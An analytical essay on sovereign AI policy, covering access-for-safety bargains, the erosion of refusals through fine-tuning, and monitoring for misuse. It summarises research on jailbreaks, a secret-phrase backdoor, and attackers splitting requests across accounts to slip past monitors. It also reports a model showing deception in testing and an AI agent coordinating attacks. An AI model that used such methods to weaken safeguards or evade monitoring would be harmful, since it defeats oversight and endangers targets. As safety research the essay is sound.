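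The Medicare breach counts against this argument, at least for harms that leave no visible victim. Services Australia learned of it only because OpenAI had searched its own records. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Information Age reported that the company was spending over $500,000 a day reviewing about 50 petabytes of data. No Australian agency could have run that search, because OpenAI held the data. Local institutions are better placed than the provider to notice harms that people complain about, but less able to find those that appear only in the provider's records.

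### When the state is the danger

In all four arguments, the government is the overseer, but a government can also misuse a model. Chatham House warns that states could use sovereign AI for automated repression and surveillance. The UAE version of ChatGPT also raises a concern about control of content. A state that runs the model on its own machines can add censorship instructions and search the logs for dissidents, and no outside company can notice or refuse.

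Democracies also exempt some government uses of AI from oversight. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, according to Mayer Brown, and the EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Governments most want air-gapped models in these same areas.

A foreign provider may not protect against this, since it may give in to a government to keep access to that government's market. But while it runs the model, it can see some abuses and refuse to help. Most of this protection is lost when the model runs on-premise or air-gapped, and open-weight models don't provide it.

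Courts, parliaments and the press are the other protection, and they worked reasonably well in Australia. The timeline of the Medicare breach became public because a senator, Fatima Payman, asked for the documents, and the disclosure embarrassed both the government and OpenAI. Where such institutions are weak, the accountability argument fails because citizens can't challenge or remove the people who set the rules. The argument about noticing harm locally mostly fails too, because people have little reason to report harm that the state itself causes, though officials may still pursue fraud or cyberattacks.

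The argument about shared failure holds regardless of who governs, because it depends on how the systems are built. The argument about inspection holds only in part. A security service can examine weights as well as a university can, but it may keep its findings secret or use the same access to train the model to censor. If the government publishes the weights, researchers abroad can check them, but they can't see the instructions and filters the government adds on its own machines.

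## The case for trading access for safety commitments

Some people think that who owns a model matters less than the terms on which a country can use it. Eleven days after Washington restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, Ito wrote in *AI sovereignty is about options, not ownership* (June 2026) that access to frontier systems had itself become a strategic concern. When governments buy sovereignty products, Meinhardt and colleagues advise them to widen their choices without losing access to frontier systems.

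On this view, a government can get test results, incident reports and a say in monitoring by negotiating for them, whether or not it holds the model weights. The main proposal is that a country makes commitments on safety and security in return for assured access to frontier models, meaning access that nobody abroad can cut off at will.

### The Stanford and Carnegie memo

Researchers at Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment discuss this bargain in their memo on AI sovereignty, which draws on their own research and a workshop they held on 17 June 2026. Stanford FSI lists the participants as experts from civil society, industry and academia, so the workshop's information about what governments want was probably second-hand.

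The memo describes the goal of most countries as "AI agency", the ability to carry out choices that serve their own interests. Few seek complete self-sufficiency. They are likely to combine assured access to foreign models with cheaper domestic or adapted open models, in case they lose that access. Many domestic projects lack clear funding and technical expertise.

Getting governments to make safety commitments requires a bargain because, according to the memo, debates about sovereignty rarely concern shared catastrophic risks. Governments that feared these risks would make the commitments without one, but most others will want something in exchange.

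The United States may be able to trade access to its frontier models for safety commitments. "Good enough" AI could meet most of a country's needs, but the country may still want a frontier model for a few demanding jobs. How much it would give up for one depends on how far open models fall behind. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the gap at more than six months in general and about three months for some abilities. If the gap stays that small, many governments can do without the trade.

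### Three obstacles

The memo's first obstacle is that many governments don't trust American assurances, and events since the workshop have given them more reason not to. At the G7 summit that week, leaders discussed letting a few "trusted partners" use American frontier models despite the restrictions (Rose, Rinke and Payne, *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). The summit ended with a pledge of closer coordination, but the scheme was still under discussion (techpartner.news, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June but kept the power to withdraw access (Axios, *Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026).

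Britain then found that its access for testing was just as easy to interrupt. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. According to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026), Anthropic didn't give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model. The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain has one of the best-funded testing institutes in the world and is a close American ally, so a country with neither advantage should expect less reliable access.

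The second obstacle is weak leverage. The bargain looks most workable for countries that have something the United States wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy. It is unclear what other countries could offer. Even strong leverage may not last, because threatening to withhold a mineral or close a market gives the other side a reason to find alternatives. Stanford FSI warns that such leverage may work only once.

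The third obstacle is that countries see the risks differently. In much of the world, people worry more about losing work or being paid less for it than about a catastrophe. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI sovereignty paradox at home and abroad* (2026) describes the same priorities at India's AI summit, where Prime Minister Modi emphasised fair access and inclusive growth.

The gap seems narrower for cyberattacks, at least in richer countries. The EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, to study its implications. The Commission's July 2026 cybersecurity action plan also calls for structured ways to get secure access to advanced models, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Australia decided to create a safety regulator within months of learning about the Medicare breach. A bargain that starts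 with cybersecurity therefore has a better chance than one that starts with the loss of human control.

The memo adds that many experts doubt the US government has the capacity to run such a complicated partnership policy. Philanthropic organisations have begun brokering agreements between American developers and poorer countries for particular uses, though nobody knows whether these can grow into a wider system.

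### What American programmes require

The US government already has programmes that promote American AI to other countries, but they require little on safety. In the American AI Exports Program, groups of companies assemble complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications, and the government promotes those it selects to foreign buyers. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) bars members controlled by a "country of concern" and normally requires Americans to own at least 51 percent of any company that supplies a closed model. Applicants must also describe their privacy and cybersecurity measures and how they will comply with export controls.

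The eligibility rules and selection criteria don't require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities or to tell the buyer about an incident. Officials may consider "other risk-mitigation considerations", so they could take into account a company's offer to do either. Selection doesn't guarantee an export licence, so the programme doesn't assure access either. In exceptional cases a foreign company can supply the model for a package sold in its own country, so even a model trained in the buyer's country could enter the programme without a safety test.

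Pax Silica, a US-led pact on the supply chains behind AI, is similar. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (Kertai, 2026) reports that it had 25 signatories by August 2026. Its declaration, reprinted in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, calls "trustworthy systems" essential but doesn't define them. The signatories will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology, and want to work together to protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. The text doesn't require anyone to test models, report incidents or withdraw a faulty system.

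In June 2026, 35 countries signed a separate statement on "AI opportunity". The text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs supports "pro-innovation" regulation and has no safety duties either. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of the initiative, said at the signing that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) is dated the same day, 25 June. The restrictions on Anthropic's models were still in force then, so the EU evidently didn't make assured access a condition of joining.

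Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* acknowledges that critics call Pax Silica non-binding and centred on the United States. Being non-binding has an advantage for safety, because membership doesn't seem to stop a government from setting its own rules. Australia signed the declaration in December 2025 and announced its mandatory safety regime eleven months later.

### Treaties that trade technology for safety

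Two proposals would write the exchange into international law. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, Stauffacher (2026) proposes a binding agreement on only two dangers: loss of human control over the most advanced systems, and their misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. It would cover models that meet a training threshold of roughly 10^26 to 10^27 computing operations and show abilities well beyond those of earlier models. Governments would cooperate voluntarily on testing methods and a common format for incident reports. Each country would continue to decide everything else, including rules on data storage and content.

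In return, poorer countries would get shared regional computing centres, publicly funded open models and help adapting open models. They wouldn't get a right to use closed frontier models, so this bargain offers different benefits from the one in the Stanford and Carnegie memo. Stauffacher takes the idea from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which paired restrictions with a promise to share peaceful nuclear technology. He also treats the treaty as a warning, because many countries in the Global South think they never received all the technology they were promised.

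*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes trading access to chips instead. A country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. This would directly affect countries that want to train or host models at home, since almost all of them need foreign chips. But it requires the countries that control the chips to insist on safety rules. The US instead loosened its controls in July 2026, when it let approved organisations in the UAE receive advanced chips without a licence.

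### A third stack

Access alone would leave the most important decisions about training to the provider. Uppsala University (2026) argues that "access is not safety" and cites Anthropic's Mythos 5, which Europe wanted to use. During cyber testing in July 2026, the model behaved in ways that the UK AI Security Institute called its clearest real-world evidence so far of risks from autonomy and deception. A customer with assured access to Mythos 5 would still have received a model with those faults. The university proposes a multinational partnership that could build safety into training.

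Several other proposals would have middle powers build a "third stack", meaning a set of chips, data centres, models and applications that depends on neither the United States nor China. Brookings' *Making the case for a third AI technology stack* (2025) calls for Europe to lead it, ideally with American participation. Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (2026) argues for open models that any country can study and change. Taylor and Tan's *Public AI is the new multilateralism* points to the 1970s, when European governments pooled money and talent in industry.

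Abecassis and colleagues make the most detailed case. They compare four ways for a mid-sized economy to get frontier AI: importing closed models, adopting open ones, backing a national champion, or joining a multinational partnership. They argue that only the partnership can reach the frontier at a bearable cost while protecting sovereignty. They note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and hope to "call home" many of them.

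The partners would need far more computing capacity to match the United States. In October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while the other G7 countries together had 79,000. The EU plans five large sites with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027, but American companies are expanding too. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* expects five of them to spend over $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, and recommends that middle powers concentrate on critical and regulated uses, where control matters more than cost.

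Sharing the bill is difficult even if the total is affordable. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028. Ten countries splitting this equally would pay about $2.1 billion each. If one dropped out, the others would pay about $2.3 billion each. If the group published the model's weights, the country that left could still use it for free, so every member has a reason to let the others pay. The group could restrict the model to members, but then outsiders could no longer inspect it, and outside inspection is one of the main attractions of an open stack.

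Stanford FSI adds that the coalition would have to agree on common standards for buying AI so that its members could pool their purchasing power. Washington might see the project as a threat and offer individual countries better terms to stay out. Accepting would make sense for each country but would make the project less likely to survive.

If the partnership succeeded, it would avoid some of the safety problems of separate national models. It would add one frontier developer instead of ten and keep scarce testers on one team. Member governments could inspect the weights and training records, but they would still have to agree on who could order the model withdrawn.

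### What one agreement might contain

A hypothetical country of 20 million people wants an American frontier model for its ministries, hosted in a domestic data centre. It could ask the provider for four things, and the provider could ask for five in return.

| Clause | Who wants it | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| The country's safety institute tests each new model before release | Country | Yes, by voluntary arrangement in Britain and the United States |
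| The provider reports serious incidents within 72 hours | Country | Partly: New York and California require reports, but only to their own state offices |
| The provider gives a year's notice before ending service, except in an emergency | Country | None that binds the US government |
| The country keeps the logs | Country | Yes, in commercial contracts |
| The country guards the weights to an agreed standard and admits inspectors | Provider | Partly: the US attached unpublished security conditions to Gulf chip sales |
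| Only approved organisations use the system | Provider | Yes, for chips shipped to the UAE |
| The country searches its logs for signs of misuse and passes on what it finds | Provider | None in the American programmes |
| The country installs safety fixes within days | Provider | None in the American programmes |
| The country invests in the provider's infrastructure | Provider | Yes, in OpenAI for Countries |

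Giving governments access to test models has the most precedents. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let US officials evaluate models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). But Britain's testing arrangement was voluntary, and a request from the White House was enough to interrupt it. There is also a precedent for incident reporting. A US task force announced in October 2026 that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times.

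Some providers seem willing to negotiate. At the G7 summit, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that countries cooperate on structured access to frontier models and on the risks of cyberattacks and bioterrorism, according to an anonymous source cited in PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman called for an international testing forum. The meeting produced no binding commitments, according to Constantin's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026). In its published offer, OpenAI has asked partner countries to invest in its Stargate data centres, but not to search for misuse or install fixes.

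Those two duties would improve safety the most in this example, because the country holds the logs and the provider can't see misuse without them. They are also easy for the provider to request. The country might accept them in return for continuity of service, but a provider can't promise that alone, since the Commerce Department can override any contract the provider signs. The US government would have to join the agreement and limit its power to cut off access, for example by agreeing to use it only in emergencies that it must explain to the country.

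Without such a promise, a prudent government would keep an open-weight model in reserve. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) recommends that American companies keep offering open-weight models to markets that demand them, though it acknowledges that such models weaken safeguards.

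## Does safety training survive local fine-tuning?

A government that keeps an open-weight model in reserve will usually want to adapt it, for example to write good Thai or answer questions about Norwegian benefits law. The further training this takes can weaken the refusals the original provider built in, even if all the new data is harmless. This problem arises in locally fine-tuned versions and adapted open-weight models, and it mostly affects two oversight tasks, testing and setting rules of behaviour.

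### How many national models are adaptations

Pablo Chavez's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* breaks down January 2026 data from CNAS's index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of 50 language-model projects, 40 disclosed how they built their models. Seventeen built from scratch, 19 built on an existing open-weight model, and 4 did both. The 23 projects that used an existing model named 36 base models between them. Meta's Llama accounted for 14 of the 36, Mistral's models for 7, Google's Gemma for 6 and Alibaba's Qwen for 5.

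Those 36 are uses of a base model rather than projects, which makes Llama's share look smaller than it is. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, with data to June 2026, counts by project and finds that 14 of the 25 projects that name a base model use Llama. The rest of the roughly 63 projects either train from scratch or don't disclose their base model. The same page counts 21 from-scratch projects, about a third of the total, while CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) puts the share at about 40 percent. On either figure, adaptation is common, and it may be more common than the disclosed cases show.

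Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, Indonesia's Sahabat-AI and Greece's Krikri all build on Llama, and the UAE's K2-Think builds on Qwen. A programme can also switch methods between versions. A table published by Lawfare lists the first version of Singapore's SEA-LION as trained from scratch and the second as based on Llama 3. Of the 50 national projects in Chavez's count, 43 had released their weights in some open form or announced that they would. A ministry or company may therefore be fine-tuning a model that someone else has already fine-tuned.

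### How refusals get into a model

After pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model only continues text. The provider adds refusals through fine-tuning. It first uses instruction tuning, which trains the model on example requests with good answers, some of which are polite refusals. The provider then usually trains the model on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they preferred. Direct preference optimisation trains the model on the preferred and rejected answers without a separate scoring model.

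The refusals end up in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, and later training changes those weights. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write out what ordinary fine-tuning does. It looks for a change Δθ to the existing weights θ that minimises

−Σ log p(aᵢ | xᵢ; θ + Δθ),

where xᵢ is a request in the new data (with any standing instructions) and aᵢ is the answer the developer wants. The sum runs over the new examples only. If they are all about tax forms, nothing in the calculation penalises a change that also makes the model readier to explain how to build a bomb.

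National developers use three methods, often one after another:

- **Continued pretraining** runs the model over a large amount of raw text in the national language. It can change every weight. A developer who starts from a provider's raw pretrained model has no refusals to lose and has to build them from nothing.
- **Instruction tuning** uses requests and answers in the national language, typically thousands of them.
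- **Adapters** leave the original weights frozen and train a small addition. The usual kind, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, writes the change to each table of weights as the product of two thin tables. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers and a rank of 16, that means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8 percent. If the developer keeps the adapter separate, it can remove it and get the original model back.

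Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning on harmless data weakens safety training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several explanations from earlier work: safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, it sits in a small part of the weights, and a model tends to revert to what it learned in pretraining, where it saw far more data. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss as ordinary forgetting, which happens when a network learns a second task without practising the first. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that the examples that change the weights most do most of the harm and push the model back towards its pretrained behaviour. This best fits the explanation that models revert to their pretraining, though more than one explanation could be true.

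### What harmless tuning does

Qi and colleagues made the problem widely known in 2023. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 chat model on the popular Alpaca and Dolly collections of everyday requests, then gave them 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories that the providers' own policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5. After tuning on Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst score rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama 2. Tuning on Dolly did somewhat less damage. Refusals were least reliable for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning. These models are now several generations old.

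*The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) is more recent and is the closest test of national-language tuning. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues took 1,000 everyday questions and answers, checked that none touched on safety, and translated them into eight languages, from Chinese to Irish. They used LoRA to tune six small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on each language, and compared 357 models in all. They tested the models on 440 harmful requests, which native speakers checked in every language. The table shows the percentage of these requests that each of three models complied with, before and after one pass through the tuning data.

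| Model | Tuning language | Test in English | Test in the tuning language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | Portuguese | 30.2 → 72.0 | 17.7 → 60.3 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | Hindi | 30.2 → 76.8 | 16.6 → 42.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | Portuguese | 34.5 → 49.5 | 13.2 → 25.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | Hindi | 34.5 → 50.5 | 23.0 → 13.7 |
| Qwen 3, 0.6 billion weights | Portuguese | 83.2 → 72.5 | 65.7 → 43.0 |
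| Qwen 3, 0.6 billion weights | Hindi | 83.2 → 36.5 | 42.3 → 4.8 |

The same harmless data made one model much less safe and another apparently safer. After tuning on Hindi, the Llama model complied with more harmful requests in English and fewer in Hindi, so a tester who tried only one language would have been misled about the other. A larger Gemma model, with 4 billion weights, barely changed in English after tuning on English, but after tuning on Portuguese it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Some models kept their scores on a knowledge test while their refusals weakened, so testing general ability would not have revealed the loss of safety.

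The Qwen result is less reassuring than it looks because the model also became less willing to answer harmless questions. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that it was breaking down. When they tuned models for five passes, compliance often fell to zero because the models could no longer answer much.

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) gives the best reason to doubt that fine-tuning normally reduces safety. The team, at Canada's National Research Council, argues that many earlier experiments used arbitrary settings that nobody would choose for a real product. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models for tasks such as school mathematics and science questions, where they could check whether the model had improved, and tested each version with 1,840 harmful prompts. Safety generally fell during the first two passes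 through the training data and then recovered. At the end, the two models with 8 billion weights were about as safe as at the start, a 4-billion-weight Qwen model was safer, and only the smallest Llama was less safe.

They also found that part of the apparent damage came from the automated judge used to score the answers. Models tuned on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered a harmful request with a single letter, and the judge marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. Two judges could rate the same model differently. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, had already shown that minor changes to the test conditions could shift the result substantially.

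But the Canadian team tuned only on English data, so its recovery may not carry over to a model that is learning a new language. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies and cites one in which tuning on new languages weakened refusals, even with harmless data. Hawkins and colleagues tried a few models with 8 to 14 billion weights, in English and Hindi, and saw the same split as before, with Llama becoming more compliant in English and the Qwen models less so. Neither team tested anything close to the size of the largest national models, such as A.X K1, a model with 519 billion weights that SK Telecom trained from scratch.

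### Narrow tuning that spreads

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that misbehaviour a model learns in a narrow task can spread to unrelated ones. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites that result together with one by Cloud and colleagues, who found that a model can pick up behavioural traits from training data that seems unrelated to them. This second result could matter for national projects, because developers who lack text in their own language often use another model to write or translate it.

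The damage may be hard to undo. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports that a model that answers questions about images began to misbehave on ordinary pictures after it was tuned on a narrow dataset. After further training on harmless examples, its misalignment score in one published case fell from 95 to 55, but the answer was still judgmental and stereotyped. These experiments used data chosen to cause trouble, so they don't show how often a national developer would include such data by accident.

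### The sovereign LLM study

*Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few studies to test actual national models for safety. It came from Seoul National University, with some funding from the ministry that runs South Korea's national model project. The study compared ten models in English, French, Chinese, Korean, Thai and Norwegian. Its definition of "sovereign" is broad enough to include Mistral's and Alibaba's large models. Two of the ten, Typhoon from the Thai company SCBX and Nordic-Llama from the research centre AI Sweden, are direct adaptations of Llama 3.

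The study had three parts. First, the models answered between 100 and 227 multiple-choice questions per language, taken from sources such as citizenship tests, school exams and civil service exams. Next, 15 native speakers rated the models' answers to 30 questions about local customs and their continuations of six well-known novels, without knowing which model had written what. Finally, the team tested safety by rewriting each of ten harmful requests, on subjects such as crime, self-harm and hate speech, in 75 ways known to get past refusals, which made 750 attempts per model.

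| Model | Exam in home language (% correct) | GPT-4o, same exam | Llama 3 8B, same exam | Attempts that got past refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperClovaX (Korean) | 71.7 | 87.6 | 37.9 | not reported |
| Exaone 3 (Korean) | 44.8 | 87.6 | 37.9 | 36.5 |
| Typhoon (Thai) | 45.8 | 72.7 | 47.1 | 34.0 |
| Nordic-Llama (Norwegian) | 61.4 | 95.0 | 62.4 | 70.8 |
| Mistral-123B (French) | 95.2 | 98.1 | 81.9 | 56.8 |
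| Qwen2-72B (Chinese) | 85.3 | 81.7 | 45.9 | 61.5 |

Llama 3 8B complied with harmful requests in 15.6 percent of jailbreak attempts. Typhoon's rate was more than twice as high, and Nordic-Llama's was four and a half times as high. Both adapted models scored about the same on the exam as the original Llama. Nordic-Llama also answered five of the ten harmful requests when they were asked without a jailbreak, while Llama refused all ten.

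Of the national models in the table, only Alibaba's beat GPT-4o on its home country's exam. Chae and colleagues conclude that national models don't always serve their own users better, and that developers who assume they do may neglect safety. Native speakers rated some national models more favorably. They gave Typhoon's Thai 3 out of 5 for fluency in the question-answering task, against 1 for the original Llama, and rated HyperClovaX's continuation of a Korean novel a better cultural fit than GPT-4o's. But Nordic-Llama scored below the original Llama even for fluency in Norwegian.

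The study is weaker evidence about fine-tuning than the table suggests. If SCBX or AI Sweden started from Meta's raw pretrained model, their versions never had Meta's refusals to lose, and the gap shows only how little safety training they added. The highest rate, 73.6 percent, belonged to Ministral-8B, which Mistral built itself. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 did about as well as the small one. The amount of safety work a developer had done seems to explain these results at least as well as whether it had adapted someone else's model.

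The safety test used only ten requests and one method of attack, and the published examples are in English, so the results may not describe how Typhoon behaves in Thai. There were only fifteen raters across six languages. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have released many since. This evidence is still enough to show that a government can't assume an adapted model is as safe as the original.

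### Remedies during tuning

The simplest remedy is to mix refusals into the new training data. When Qi and colleagues tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca alone, the share of worst-scored answers rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent. Adding 500 safety examples lowered it to 19.7 percent, which reversed less than half of the increase, and adding 1,000 didn't help further.

The language of the safety examples also matters for national developers. Providers do most of their safety training in English, and it transfers poorly to other languages. In an early test cited by Lemofouet and colleagues, harmful requests got past GPT-4's refusals 79 percent of the time in languages with little training data, and less than 15 percent of the time in widely used ones. Hausa speakers therefore had less protection to lose, and careful local tuning could leave the model safer than the provider's version. The review describes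 a project for Singlish, Singapore's local English, that cut toxic output by 99 percent. The quality of the examples matters more than the quantity. A Hindi project got as much from 40,000 filtered examples as from 200,000 unfiltered ones, while another team that copied refusals from a stronger model made its results worse until it removed the ambiguous ones.

Developers can also choose their ordinary training data more carefully. Bach and colleagues left out the examples that would have changed the model's weights most. This preserved much more of the model's safe behaviour, with little loss of performance on the new task, and required no special safety data. Filters for toxic content would miss these examples because their text is harmless.

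### Retesting after tuning

No remedy is reliable enough to make testing unnecessary. Hawkins and colleagues recommend testing in several languages. Their models reacted so differently that a ministry would have to repeat the tests for each new base model and each round of tuning, using the original model as a comparison. It would also need people who speak the language to check the translated requests and, because automated judges make mistakes, to read a sample of the answers. A deployer that holds the weights can do all this without asking the provider. One that buys a finished model from a contractor can at least test the model's answers.

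Such tests catch accidents better than sabotage. Qi and colleagues trained a model that gave the worst kind of answer to 4.2 percent of harmful requests in an ordinary test, but to 63.3 percent when the request included a secret phrase. A government that doesn't trust whoever tuned its model also needs to know what was in the training data. Who is legally responsible for the tuned model depends on the country.

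### Tuning on the provider's machines

A provider can also do the tuning itself. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains the model and hosts the result without handing over the weights. This lets the provider screen the data, add its own safety examples, test the new version and refuse to release it. The provider can also check prompts and answers with filters that run outside the model, which tuning can't weaken.

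Fine-tuning through the provider did not protect safety training well in 2023. Qi and colleagues tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own service, so the rise from 5.5 to 31.8 percent happened under the provider's control. In a separate test, OpenAI's screening let through all 100 openly harmful examples they submitted. They told OpenAI before they published, and providers may have improved their checks since. A more lasting drawback is that the provider has to read the training data, and many governments want control precisely so that a foreign company can't read their files.

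A deployer can instead run filters outside the model on its own machines, and locally built filters may work better. LionGuard 2, a filter for Singapore's mix of languages, outperformed commercial moderation services across 17 benchmarks, according to Lemofouet and colleagues. But the deployer can also switch its filter off, and if it publishes the model's weights, people who download them don't have to use a filter.

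### Safety before tuning begins

Remedies that the original provider applies during pretraining require the least work from a national developer. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) compares models that learned safe behaviour from the start with standard models that learned it only after pretraining. Both kinds initially refused harmful requests well. After harmless fine-tuning on school mathematics, attacks succeeded nearly four times as often as before against the standard models, but only slightly more often against the others. If this holds for larger models and for fine-tuning in other languages, a ministry could adapt a model trained this way with much less risk of accidentally weakening its safety behaviour.

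Providers can also remove dangerous material from the pretraining data, so that the model learns less of it. In 2023 Qi and colleagues expected this to be expensive and incomplete, because a model trained mostly on suitable text may still generalise to harmful answers, though perhaps fewer and milder ones. Every national version built on such a model would start with the same gaps, and fine-tuning it on tax law or Thai novels is unlikely to fill them. Someone with the weights and the removed material could still train the model on it.

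## Can misuse be monitored when the customer holds the data or the machine?

Training and data filtering don't stop every harmful request, so providers also monitor how people use their models. This requires reading customers' text, which many governments and companies don't want to allow. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each built a system meant to detect misuse without keeping customers' text. The systems were designed mainly for banks, hospitals and other businesses, but a ministry that wants to hold its own logs faces the same problem.

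### From single exchanges to patterns

Monitoring usually starts with a classifier, a model trained to score a prompt or an answer for signs of a particular kind of misuse, such as hacking. If the score passes a threshold, the system can block the answer or send the exchange for review. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists blocking and monitoring as separate defences. Monitoring also requires people, and the team described in Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) includes data scientists, engineers and specialists in policy, enforcement and threat intelligence.

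The threshold can't be very low, because people who defend networks ask many of the same questions as people who attack them. Anthropic runs a programme that lets security professionals do legitimate work its cyber safeguards would otherwise interrupt, but they must let it retain their data, which it can review later.

Attackers can stay under the threshold by splitting up their work. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of someone who asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. Real operations already split their work this way. Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 described one aimed at roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords between sessions.

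A made-up case shows how much a monitor gains by combining requests. Five accounts send four requests each. One asks about flaws in an old version of some remote-access software, and the others ask about administration scripts, security logs, moving large files and how hospitals back up their records. Suppose each request is only twice as likely to come from an attacker as from an honest user, and that the odds of an attack before anyone reads the requests are 1 to 100,000. Under Bayes' rule each request doubles the odds, so after *k* requests they are

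2^k to 100,000.

The provider sets its alarm at a probability of 50 percent.

| What the monitor can combine | Requests | Odds of an attack | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exchange at a time | 1 | 2 to 100,000 | 0.002% |
| One account | 4 | 16 to 100,000 | 0.016% |
| Half of the requests | 10 | 1,024 to 100,000 | 1% |
| All five accounts | 20 | 1,048,576 to 100,000 | 91% |

The first row always applies to a provider that discards each exchange after checking it. If five countries run separate copies of the model and the attacker uses one account in each, the second row applies to every operator. Spreading the requests evenly over 60 days also helps the attacker, because a 30-day log then holds only about ten of them.

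The calculation makes the monitor look more effective than it would be, for two reasons. It treats the twenty requests as independent, but a hospital's own security tester might send all of them for legitimate reasons, so a real system should give them less weight. It also assumes that the monitor can tell which accounts belong together. A service with a million accounts has about 8 × 10^27 possible groups of five, far too many to check, so the monitor needs a clue such as a shared payment card, a shared network address or the name of the same hospital. The provider may have the first two in its account records even when it keeps no prompts, but the hospital's name appears only in the prompts themselves.

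### The retention dispute

Anthropic concluded that it had to keep customers' prompts and answers. From 9 June 2026, it required organisations using Claude Fable 5 to let it store them for 30 days. A US export directive took the model offline for part of that month. The storage requirement affected only organisations with zero data retention, including those that used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic already kept the conversations of people on its consumer plans.

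Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that banks, healthcare providers and law firms said privacy rules prevented them from using the model on those terms, and that Microsoft restricted its use inside the company. In an August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic had called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". It had also predicted that customers would dislike the policy, and that the policy could hurt its business if competitors didn't follow.

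OpenAI didn't do the same. On 19 August, about a week after that report, it previewed a system called Private Safety Processing in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that some serious risks show up only across several interactions, but said it could look for them without giving its staff access to the text.

Anthropic changed course on 1 September, when it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, it had designed the system with more than 100 customers and would let eligible ones use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until the system was ready. The public beta came in late November, according to Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*. Some customers may therefore have used these models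 for nearly three months with checks on single requests only, although in August Anthropic had called the wider monitoring essential. A provider acting alone will find it hard to keep an unpopular safeguard when its customers can go elsewhere.

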